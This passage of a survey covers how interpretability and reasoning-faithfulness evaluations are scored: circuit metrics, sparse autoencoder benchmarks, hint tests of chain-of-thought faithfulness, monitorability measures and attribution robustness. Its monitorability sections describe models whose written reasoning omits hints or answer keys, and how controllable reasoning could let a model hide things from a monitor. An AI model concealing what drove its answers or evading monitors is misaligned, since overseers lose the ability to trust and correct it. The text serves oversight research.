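The semi-synthetic models provide more independent evidence because their circuits are known. On one of these tasks, the score with zeros misranked the known circuit and an edited one in 71.7% of comparisons, and the edited circuits it favoured agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. This result is probably not just an artefact of the yardstick, though the letter-counting transformer shows that even a known circuit may be complete for only one type of replacement.

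The study gives good reason not to choose a circuit by its faithfulness score alone. Different mechanisms can produce the same answers, so the study does not show that the circuit with better agreement is the model's real mechanism, a limit Geng and colleagues also acknowledge.

### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which standardizes many of the choices that had varied between studies. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with models from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Every prompt has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement signals, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark.

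The benchmark defines a circuit's faithfulness as

f = [ m(C) − m(∅) ] / [ m(N) − m(∅) ],

where m is the preference for the right answer over the partner prompt's answer. N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit's preference is as strong as the full model's.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two different goals, so they defined two metrics. Each covers circuits of many sizes, where k is the share of the network's connections in the circuit:

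CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how strongly circuits perform the task, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better. If f is 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR is 1.5 and CMD is 0.5. The full model has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0, so the circuits score better than the full model on CPR but worse on CMD.

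Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the benchmark. These are some of the IOI results:

| Method | GPT-2 CPR | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen-2.5 CPR | Qwen-2.5 CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Average of four methods | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG with unstable connections filtered out | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
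| Scoring of whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Averaging several methods gave the best CPR, and filtering out connections whose effect changed sign between samples did especially well on CMD. The path method was competitive on GPT-2 but did poorly on Qwen-2.5. Only three teams entered this track, and most of their methods have results for only some of the models and tasks.

The two metrics also describe different circuits. By definition, CMD cannot be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, so a set of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, but the table lists 0.03. Each method must therefore have produced one set of circuits for CPR and another for CMD, so the scores in a row do not describe a single explanation.

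A method can score well on the benchmark's tasks and still fail to find a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit, and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Replacing connections one at a time and measuring the exact effects scored only 0.28, even though this method had one of the best CMD scores for IOI on GPT-2, at 0.02. They suggest that the method may have had too few examples, and that single replacements can miss the joint effects of several connections.

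### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers also compare circuits to find out whether two models solve a task the same way. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (July 2026), Sheng and Fu examined transformers that predict the next step of short logical proofs. They extracted three types of circuit: a compact one that preserves the prediction, a broader one that includes supporting components, and one pruned up to a fixed limit on performance loss.

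Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one that had most of its weights set to zero. The groups of connections they compared had little in common, with overlap sometimes close to chance. The overlap between each model's ten highest-scoring attention heads was high, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them to include. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. For example, if two models each had 1,000 heads, all tied, a rule that takes the first ten would select the same ten heads in both, whereas random selections would have only 0.1 heads in common on average.

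Sheng and Fu's ranking of training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits was more robust. The order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction of the compact circuit. For the two larger circuit types, it also stayed the same whether they treated two parts of an attention head as one component or two. They recommend that researchers report which circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

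### Scores for learned internal features

Circuits made of attention heads and neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this by rewriting a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x is the original activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, h holds the strength of each feature, and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Developers have mostly judged new designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, meaning a given number of active features.

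Better sparsity can make features less meaningful. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for mammals and another for pigs, so that a mention of a pig activates both. Training can reduce the two active features to one by adding the mammal information to the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive for pigs. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "mammal" feature no longer detects all mammals. Researchers call this feature absorption.

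*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders on eight metrics. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts at separate levels, reconstructed activations less well than two rival designs at the same sparsity. Yet it scored best on five of the eight metrics within the usual range of sparsity. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction but made absorption worse. Karvonen and colleagues rejected a single combined score because its weights would be arbitrary.

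Some of these metrics later proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the benchmark, which he had helped create, and advised against two metrics that remove selected features and measure the effect on simple classifiers. One checks whether removing the features also removes a bias, such as a link between gender and profession, and the other checks whether it harms only the intended classifier. When 500 features were removed, both scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on the bias metric. Matryoshka had led on five metrics, including these two, so there is now less evidence for its advantage.

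Chanin also found that metrics agreed less when the autoencoders were more alike. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for four variants of one design. The choice of metric therefore matters most when comparing close variants, which is the comparison developers usually make.

Steering tests measure whether strengthening a feature makes a model write about the matching concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model give steered text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them gives a score of 0. Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Wu and colleagues also tested whether methods could detect a concept in text. One of the best detectors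 used the average activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test.

A steering score depends on the dictionary and on how someone labels its features and chooses which one to strengthen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data for both steps, and sparse autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, on the same benchmark. Poor labels or choices therefore explain at least part of the original result. The paper also reports evidence that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, which is another reason not to expect sparsity and steering scores to agree.

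Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes a stricter test of whether features represent a particular variable. When adding 28 and 14, for example, a model may carry a one. If researchers give the features said to represent the carry the values they take in a sum without one, the answer should change from 42 to 32. On science questions in Gemma-2, features trained specifically to represent the answer passed a similar test 88% of the time, averaged over layers. Selected neurons passed 82% of the time and selected autoencoder features 70%.

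None of these tests can show whether an autoencoder has found the units that a model really uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which those units are known. It writes children's stories, and only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each of its feed-forward layers are active at a time. They compared a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's output from that same output, with a transcoder, which predicts the output from the layer's input. The transcoder had about a quarter of the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and its features were closer to the real neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 against 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the transcoder had almost the same mathematical form as the layer it was copying, with the same number of units and the same limit of eight active ones, so its advantage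 may be smaller in ordinary models.

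## Faithfulness of a model's written reasoning

Anyone can read a model's written reasoning, unlike a circuit, which researchers have to search for. Finding out whether the text matches what produced the answer is harder. In the best-known check, the hint test, researchers put a known influence into the prompt and then look for it in the reasoning.

### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
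2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If 30 of 100 answers switch and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 70 cases because there is no influence to acknowledge when a model ignores the hint.

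*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) made the test prominent. It measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had apparently changed its answer. The rates were 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

"Apparently" is needed because a switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it. Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer when the decision is close, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. The test then counts the reasoning as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint, even though the model didn't use it.

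### Three classifiers, three rates

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic classifiers to judge the same reasoning from 12 open-weight models. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects and switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

| Classifier | How it works | Cases classed as faithful |
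|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Pipeline | Uses phrase matching first, then a majority vote of three language models on the cases without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the pipeline as the classifier and 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, a difference due to the classifier alone. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, but Young used different prompts and a different model version, so the classifier may account for only part of the gap between their results.

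The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth under the pipeline and third under Claude Sonnet 4. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.16 to 0.90) because there were only 12 models.

Results depended heavily on the type of hint:

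| Type of hint | Cases | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a person suggests the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency: the model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata: data attached to the question contains the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader: information about the grading points to the answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
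| Unethical: the answer comes from information the model should not have | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

### Kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much two classifiers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

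For the sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of cases. Chance agreement is the probability that both say "faithful" plus the probability that both say "unfaithful":

pₑ = 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537.

Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or about 0.06.

The two classifiers nearly always agreed on the worst cases, but Claude Sonnet 4 applied a much stricter standard to the rest. It agreed on 54 of the 56 cases that the pipeline classed as unfaithful, and it also classed as unfaithful 883 cases that the pipeline classed as faithful. These counts suggest that the low kappa reflects the difference in standards rather than mostly noisy labels. Given how often each classifier said "faithful", kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064.

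### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young illustrates the stricter standard with an example in which the model writes, roughly, that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The phrase matcher classes this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 classes it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry, not the professor, as the reason for the answer.

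Both standards are useful. A mention is enough for a reader who only wants to know that someone tried to influence the model, but the same text may mislead a reader who wants to know why the model chose B, since the model had chosen a different answer before the prompt referred to the professor.

With metadata hints, Claude Sonnet 4 alone classed 297 cases as faithful and the pipeline alone classed 151, so a difference in strictness can't fully explain their disagreement. In Young's example, a text calls an answer consistent with the "expected format", and Claude Sonnet 4 took this as an indirect reference to the metadata. That seems generous, because a model could write the same words about any multiple-choice question. Young had no human labels to settle such cases. All three classifiers read only the text, so none can establish whether a hint caused the answer.

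The measured rate also depends on which text researchers check. Many models write a long passage of reasoning and then a shorter answer for the user. A keyword search in *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves most things out. Either way, we can infer little about what a user sees from a rate for the full reasoning.

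### Tests that change something else

Other tests intervene at different points, and each checks a different claim.

| Test | What researchers change | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The prompt | The reasoning acknowledges the hint |
| Truncation or added mistakes | Part of the reasoning | The answer changes |
| Filler | All of the reasoning, which becomes three dots | The answer changes |
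| Unlearning | The model's weights, to remove one reasoning step | The answer given without reasoning changes |
| Counterfactual prediction | The question | A reader of the original reasoning predicts the new answer |

In the earlier example, a train leaves at 14:10, travels for 95 minutes and has to arrive before 16:00. The model writes that the train arrives at 15:45 and answers yes. In one test, researchers add a mistake by changing 15:45 to 16:45, then let the model continue. If it still answers yes, the answer did not depend on that step. In a truncation test, they cut the text off before the arrival time and ask for an answer straight away. Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

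Tests that change a model's written reasoning measure whether the model uses the text, which can differ from whether the text accurately describes its internal calculation. A model that can do a sum without writing anything will give the same answer however the text is changed, even if the original steps matched that calculation.

In a counterfactual prediction test, a reader sees the model's reasoning about the train and then predicts its answer for a journey of 120 minutes. The reasoning implies an arrival at 16:10, so the reader predicts no. But the reader could reach the same prediction without the reasoning, by adding the times. The test is informative only if readers predict better with the reasoning than without it, or if the model makes mistakes that its reasoning helps them foresee. Researchers can test interpretability tools in the same way.

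In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that editing tests show whether reasoning generally affects answers, but not whether a particular text is faithful. Their method traces a small circuit for each sentence of the reasoning and builds a graph of how the sentences relate inside the model. It then builds a second graph from the model's representations of the sentences as written, and treats a large difference between the two graphs as a sign of unfaithfulness. The method outperformed competing methods on four datasets. However, the labels used to score it came from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the result doesn't independently confirm that the circuits reveal the model's true process.

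### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any short text about it leaves things out. A text that omits the hint may still report steps that led to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints from a professor, from metadata, or from black squares that marked the suggested option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, the hint test classed at least 80% of the cases where the model switched its answer as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those cases. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of them in many combinations, and in 60% in one. This is good evidence that the reasoning mattered where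 the answer changed, because the hint was still in the prompt but no longer produced the same answer by itself. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the cases that the unlearning test could assess counted as faithful. The Gemma model did comparatively well on the dots test and poorly on the unlearning test, so the alternative tests disagree with each other as well as with the hint test.

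A further analysis found that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through its written reasoning, even when the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. For example, a hint towards B might lead the model to write arguments for B, which might then lead it to answer B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and measured faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k switched responses acknowledges the hint. With n switched responses, of which c acknowledge it,

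faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, the Gemma model's average came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. They see the rise as a sign of incompleteness, since a model that sometimes names the hint isn't systematically hiding it.

However, the rise comes partly from drawing more samples. If 4 of 32 responses acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is about 95%, but a user who receives one response still has a 12.5% chance of learning about the hint. Extra samples barely helped with the metadata and black-square hints, so the incompleteness account has less support in those cases. Zaman and Srivastava argue that failing to mention a hint is not enough to prove reasoning unfaithful, without claiming that all reasoning is faithful.

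The hint test checks only whether a model's written reasoning names what decided the answer, which is often what an auditor needs to know. It doesn't check whether the written steps contributed to the answer. Suppose a model finds an answer key in the metadata and writes three sound arguments for the answer given there. The arguments may have played a real part, but someone checking the reasoning for cheating would find nothing wrong.

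### Faithfulness and monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a given behaviour, for example how well that auditor could detect the cheating. The reader, or monitor, is often another language model. Unlike faithfulness, which relates the text to the model's computation, monitorability depends on what a particular monitor can work out from the text.

Faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's written reasoning to be useful to a monitor. A faithful proof may be too technical for the monitor to check, while reasoning that misdescribes most of the computation may still contain a telltale phrase whenever the model cheats.

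Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried to show that reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable, and monitorable without being faithful. In their first experiment, models looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal linked to identifying a flaw changed the verdict of one model, DeepSeek-14B, in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but its judgments of DeepSeek-14B's analyses were right only 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have scored 53%.

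In one case, a model claimed that embedded null characters would make a program reserve too little memory for copying text. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Two human annotators agreed moderately with each other on DeepSeek-14B's analyses (κ = 0.56), while the jury's agreement with either was only about 0.15. The humans evidently judged the analyses more reliably than the jury did.

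The second experiment used hints from an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the changes.

Neither experiment is a clean example. The effect of removing the signal was borderline (p = 0.051), and Li and colleagues do not treat it as full proof that the reasoning was faithful. In the hint experiment, a rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Still, the experiments show how easily evidence for one property can be mistaken for evidence of the other.

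### Measuring monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, proposed three kinds of evaluation. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of their tests and gives examples of each kind:

- **Intervention.** Researchers add an influence, such as an answer hint or an incentive to answer wrongly, and the monitor judges whether it affected the response.
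- **Process.** The monitor identifies steps the model took, such as which theorems it applied.
- **Outcome property.** The monitor predicts a feature of the final answer, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task that lacked necessary information.

Their metric, g-mean², multiplies the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) by the true negative rate (the share of other cases that it does not flag). A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0.

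Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any single answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. Suppose a model answers B in 60% of runs with the hint and 15% without it. The hint then accounts for at least 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the B answers. A useful monitor should flag at least that share:

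TPR = min(1, share of hinted answers flagged / share due to the hint).

If the monitor flags 45% of the B answers, its true positive rate is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. With an overall true negative rate of 0.9, g-mean² is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This accounts for switches that happen by chance, which the ordinary hint test counts as unfaithful.

A monitor can still score highly without detecting the hint's influence. Suppose it has access to the hinted answer, B, and flags all reasoning that concludes B. Its true positive rate is 1. It wrongly flags 15% of the runs without a hint and none of the hinted runs that end in another answer, so its true negative rates are 0.85 and 1. Li and colleagues found this weakness in their own hint experiment. Comparing the monitor with a rule that uses only the final answer would expose it.

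Guan and colleagues have since released most of their datasets and the code for the metric in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), along with a filter for cases where random variation outweighs the effect of the hint. Other researchers can therefore use the same metric, but their scores will still depend on the monitor they choose.

### Is written reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

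OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) examines how training affects monitorability, using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model performs without written reasoning, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning need not reveal how it did so. The second is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning text on request, since a model that can do this might be able to hide things from a monitor.

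Performance without written reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell. Some changes in architecture also improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) draws a similar conclusion from its pre-deployment tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening.

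Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, and the evidence on controllability is mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was low and fell with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability scores across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the evaluation used. A rise in controllability is therefore a reason to rerun the monitorability tests, but it can't replace their results.

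## Robustness: four properties under one name

An explanation or its score is robust if it changes little when something that should not matter is changed, but papers differ on what that something is. Miller and colleagues call circuit faithfulness metrics not robust because the scores depended on the type of ablation, while Pereira and colleagues call an attribution robust if it stays similar when the input changes slightly. These properties are largely unrelated, so a claim of robustness means little unless the authors state what they changed.

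| What changes | What should stay the same | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The input, by a small amount | The explanation, if the model treats both inputs alike | Largest change in the explanation among nearby inputs |
| The random seed, when researchers rerun the method or retrain the model | The explanation after a rerun; after retraining, only claims meant to hold for more than one model | Distance or overlap between runs |
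| The settings of the evaluation metric | The ranking of explanation methods | Rank correlation between settings |
| The model or explanation, because someone wants to mislead | The reader's conclusions about the model | Change in the explanation under attack |

Existing terms don't match these four properties. In the frameworks that Dembinsky and colleagues compared, "stability" can refer to small input changes or to reruns, and "consistency" can mean agreement between reruns or between separately trained models. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves use "continuity" for both small accidental input changes and manipulation intended to deceive.

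### Small changes to the input

Two common metrics compare the attribution φ(x) for an input x with the attributions for its neighbours x′. Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced along with infidelity, is the largest change in the attribution within a radius r:

SENS(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The local Lipschitz estimate, from David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, divides each change by the distance between the inputs:

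L(x) = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ ≠ x with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and lower values mean more stability.

For the linear model f = 3a + 2b, the gradient is (3, 2) everywhere, so its Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both 0. Gradient × input gives (3a, 2b), so its Lipschitz estimate is 3 and its maximum sensitivity is 0.3 for a radius of 0.1. Both attributions are exact. Gradient × input scores worse only because it measures each feature's contribution, which changes with the feature's value.

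Researchers can rarely search every nearby input, so they sample. Pereira and colleagues made 20 random perturbations of each input, with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05, and reported the average and the largest change. The largest of 20 sampled changes can be smaller than the true maximum, especially for one of their datasets, which had 1,776 features.

LIME and KernelSHAP use random sampling, so their attributions can differ between two runs on the same input. A sensitivity score for either method therefore mixes this noise with the effect of changing the input. Rerunning the method on the unchanged input would show how much of the score is noise.

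### When instability is a fault

Suppose a lender tells every applicant that income was the only factor in the decision. This explanation never changes, so it scores a perfect 0 on both metrics, but it reveals nothing about the model.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* makes this idea precise. Among the models that a user considers possible and that would give the observed prediction, an explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. A constant explanation rules out none. Neither does one that always names the feature with the largest value, even though it can change from one input to the next. So neither stability nor instability shows that an explanation depends on the model.

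Nearly constant explanations can occur in practice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy and another of the same kind on random labels. In their example, the SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart.

An accurate explanation can also be very unstable. For example, the gradient of f = max(a, b) is (1, 0) when a is larger and (0, 1) when b is larger, so when a and b are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can switch the gradient from one to the other.

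| Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Output change if a rises by 0.005 | Output change if b rises by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.005 | 0 |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.005 |

The gradient predicts all four changes correctly. But the two gradients are 1.41 apart while the inputs are 0.02 apart, so the Lipschitz estimate is at least 71, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer to the line a = b. A constant attribution of (0.5, 0.5) would be perfectly stable, but read as slopes, it predicts a change of 0.0025 in every case, which is wrong on both sides of the line.

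The attribution (0.5, 0.5) can still be a good answer to a different question. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the Shapley values are (0.505, 0.495) for the first input and (0.5, 0.51) for the second. They hardly change between the two inputs, and they are correct by the definition of Shapley values.

An explanation is therefore faulty if it changes while the behaviour it describes stays the same, or if it stays the same while that behaviour changes. In the max example both changed, so the jump in the explanation is information about the model.

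Accurate explanations are hard to use if they are unstable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that the gradient at one input supports no reliable conclusions about other inputs if the model's gradient could change arbitrarily fast. It becomes informative if the user knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change, or knows that it is stable around that input. For example, the gradient of max(a, b) at (1, 0.5) is (1, 0), and it stays the same for every input within a distance of 0.35. A user who knows this radius can apply the explanation to a whole region instead of a single point, so an explanation should come with a measured radius of stability.

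### Reruns and retraining

A rerun leaves the model, the input and the question unchanged, so any difference between the results is error in the method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application a model rejects with high confidence. Her top three features are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run of SHAP, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

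SHAP results vary because the method fills in unknown features with values from a random sample of the data, called the background. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP five times per input, each time with a different background of 100 rows, a common size in SHAP tutorials. They then compared all ten pairs of runs. To decide whether two top-three lists differed substantially, they used a reference level from a statistical model that randomly shuffles a shared ranking. The table gives the highest rate among five types of model, which was always the rate for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data.

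| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs whose top-three lists differed by more than the reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs. A lender that took its main reason for a refusal from a single run could easily have given a different reason after a rerun. The top feature was much steadier on German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature that led on average ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations could be unstable even for high-confidence predictions.

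The same runs looked stable when Hwang and colleagues measured the distance between attributions instead of comparing rankings. The share of pairs beyond the reference level for distance rounded to 0% on every dataset. Near-ties can produce this disagreement between the two measures. If four features receive 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 in one run and 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 in the next, the distance is only 0.045 but the ranking has reversed. The four features have similar importance in both runs, but someone shown only the top feature would get a different answer each time. Reporting the spread across runs would reveal the tie.

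A larger background should also help. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SHAP became more stable as the background grew from 100 to 1,000 rows, but the computation is slow. Even with 100 rows, a single run over 9,000 test cases from Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

Another option is to summarise the training data with a small set of typical rows, using k-means clustering. This greatly reduced the variation between runs, but moved the results away from those obtained with the full training data as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the k-means explanations had a top-three list that differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level, compared with 6% for random rows. The summary is in effect a different reference input, so its explanations measure something slightly different, and comparing reruns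 can't detect this.

LIME also has sampling error, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose LIME keeps or deletes each word with equal probability in n altered copies of a text, and gives no extra weight to copies close to the original, as it normally would. The standard error of a word's coefficient is then about 2σ/√n, where σ is the typical gap between the model's output and LIME's linear fit. If σ is 0.2, the standard error is about 0.028 with 200 copies, the number Pereira and colleagues used, and 0.006 with 5,000. With 200 copies, two words whose true coefficients differ by 0.02 could often swap places in the ranking between runs.

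Retraining is different because it produces a new model. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the background separately. They found that retraining generally changed explanations more on the two smaller datasets, while changing the background mattered more on the two larger ones. A better estimate of the Shapley values should therefore help on the larger datasets, but much of the variation on the smaller ones would remain because the models themselves differ.

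An explanation that changes after retraining may be correct both times. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data, and the two agreed on 94% of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could still differ even when both made the same prediction for a patient. Dembinsky and colleagues do not require explanations to agree across models, since two models can arrive at the same prediction in different ways. Stability under retraining matters to a scientist who wants to make a general claim, such as that blood pressure predicts a disease. An auditor examining one deployed model needs an explanation of that model, even if the explanation would change after retraining.

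The same separation is needed for circuits and learned internal features, but researchers must first decide when two components count as matching. If one training run of a sparse autoencoder absorbs a broad feature into a narrower one and another run keeps them separate, a strict matching rule would count this as a disagreement even if both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well.

### The settings of the score

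An evaluation score's own settings can change which method looks more robust. We can see this by comparing the maximum sensitivity of two attribution methods, again using max(a, b), at the input (1, 0.5).

| Radius | Gradient | Gradient × input | More stable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | Gradient |
| 0.4 | 1.41 | 1.33 | Gradient × input |

Within a radius of 0.1, a is always larger and the gradient never changes. A radius of 0.4 includes inputs where b is larger, so both attributions switch from one feature to the other. A paper that reported only one radius could recommend either method.

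The choice of ablation for circuits, the classifier for written reasoning and the reference input for attributions can have similar effects. Researchers can measure this sensitivity by repeating an evaluation with several reasonable settings and reporting the rank correlation between the results. The correlation can be low even when the metric isn't noisy. The scores at radii of 0.1 and 0.4, for example, are both exact but describe different neighbourhoods, so researchers have to state which neighbourhood matters to their readers. If the ranking changes when only the metric's random seed changes, researchers need to compute the score from more samples.

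### Explanations from an interested party

People who control a model or its explanations can make the explanations look harmless without changing the decisions. Bordt and colleagues argue that an interested party can mislead people even while using standard methods correctly.

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations by the interests of the people involved. A developer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, so the situation is cooperative. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial situation, because it has a reason to prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues limit their argument to adversarial situations and to explanations of single decisions on tabular data.

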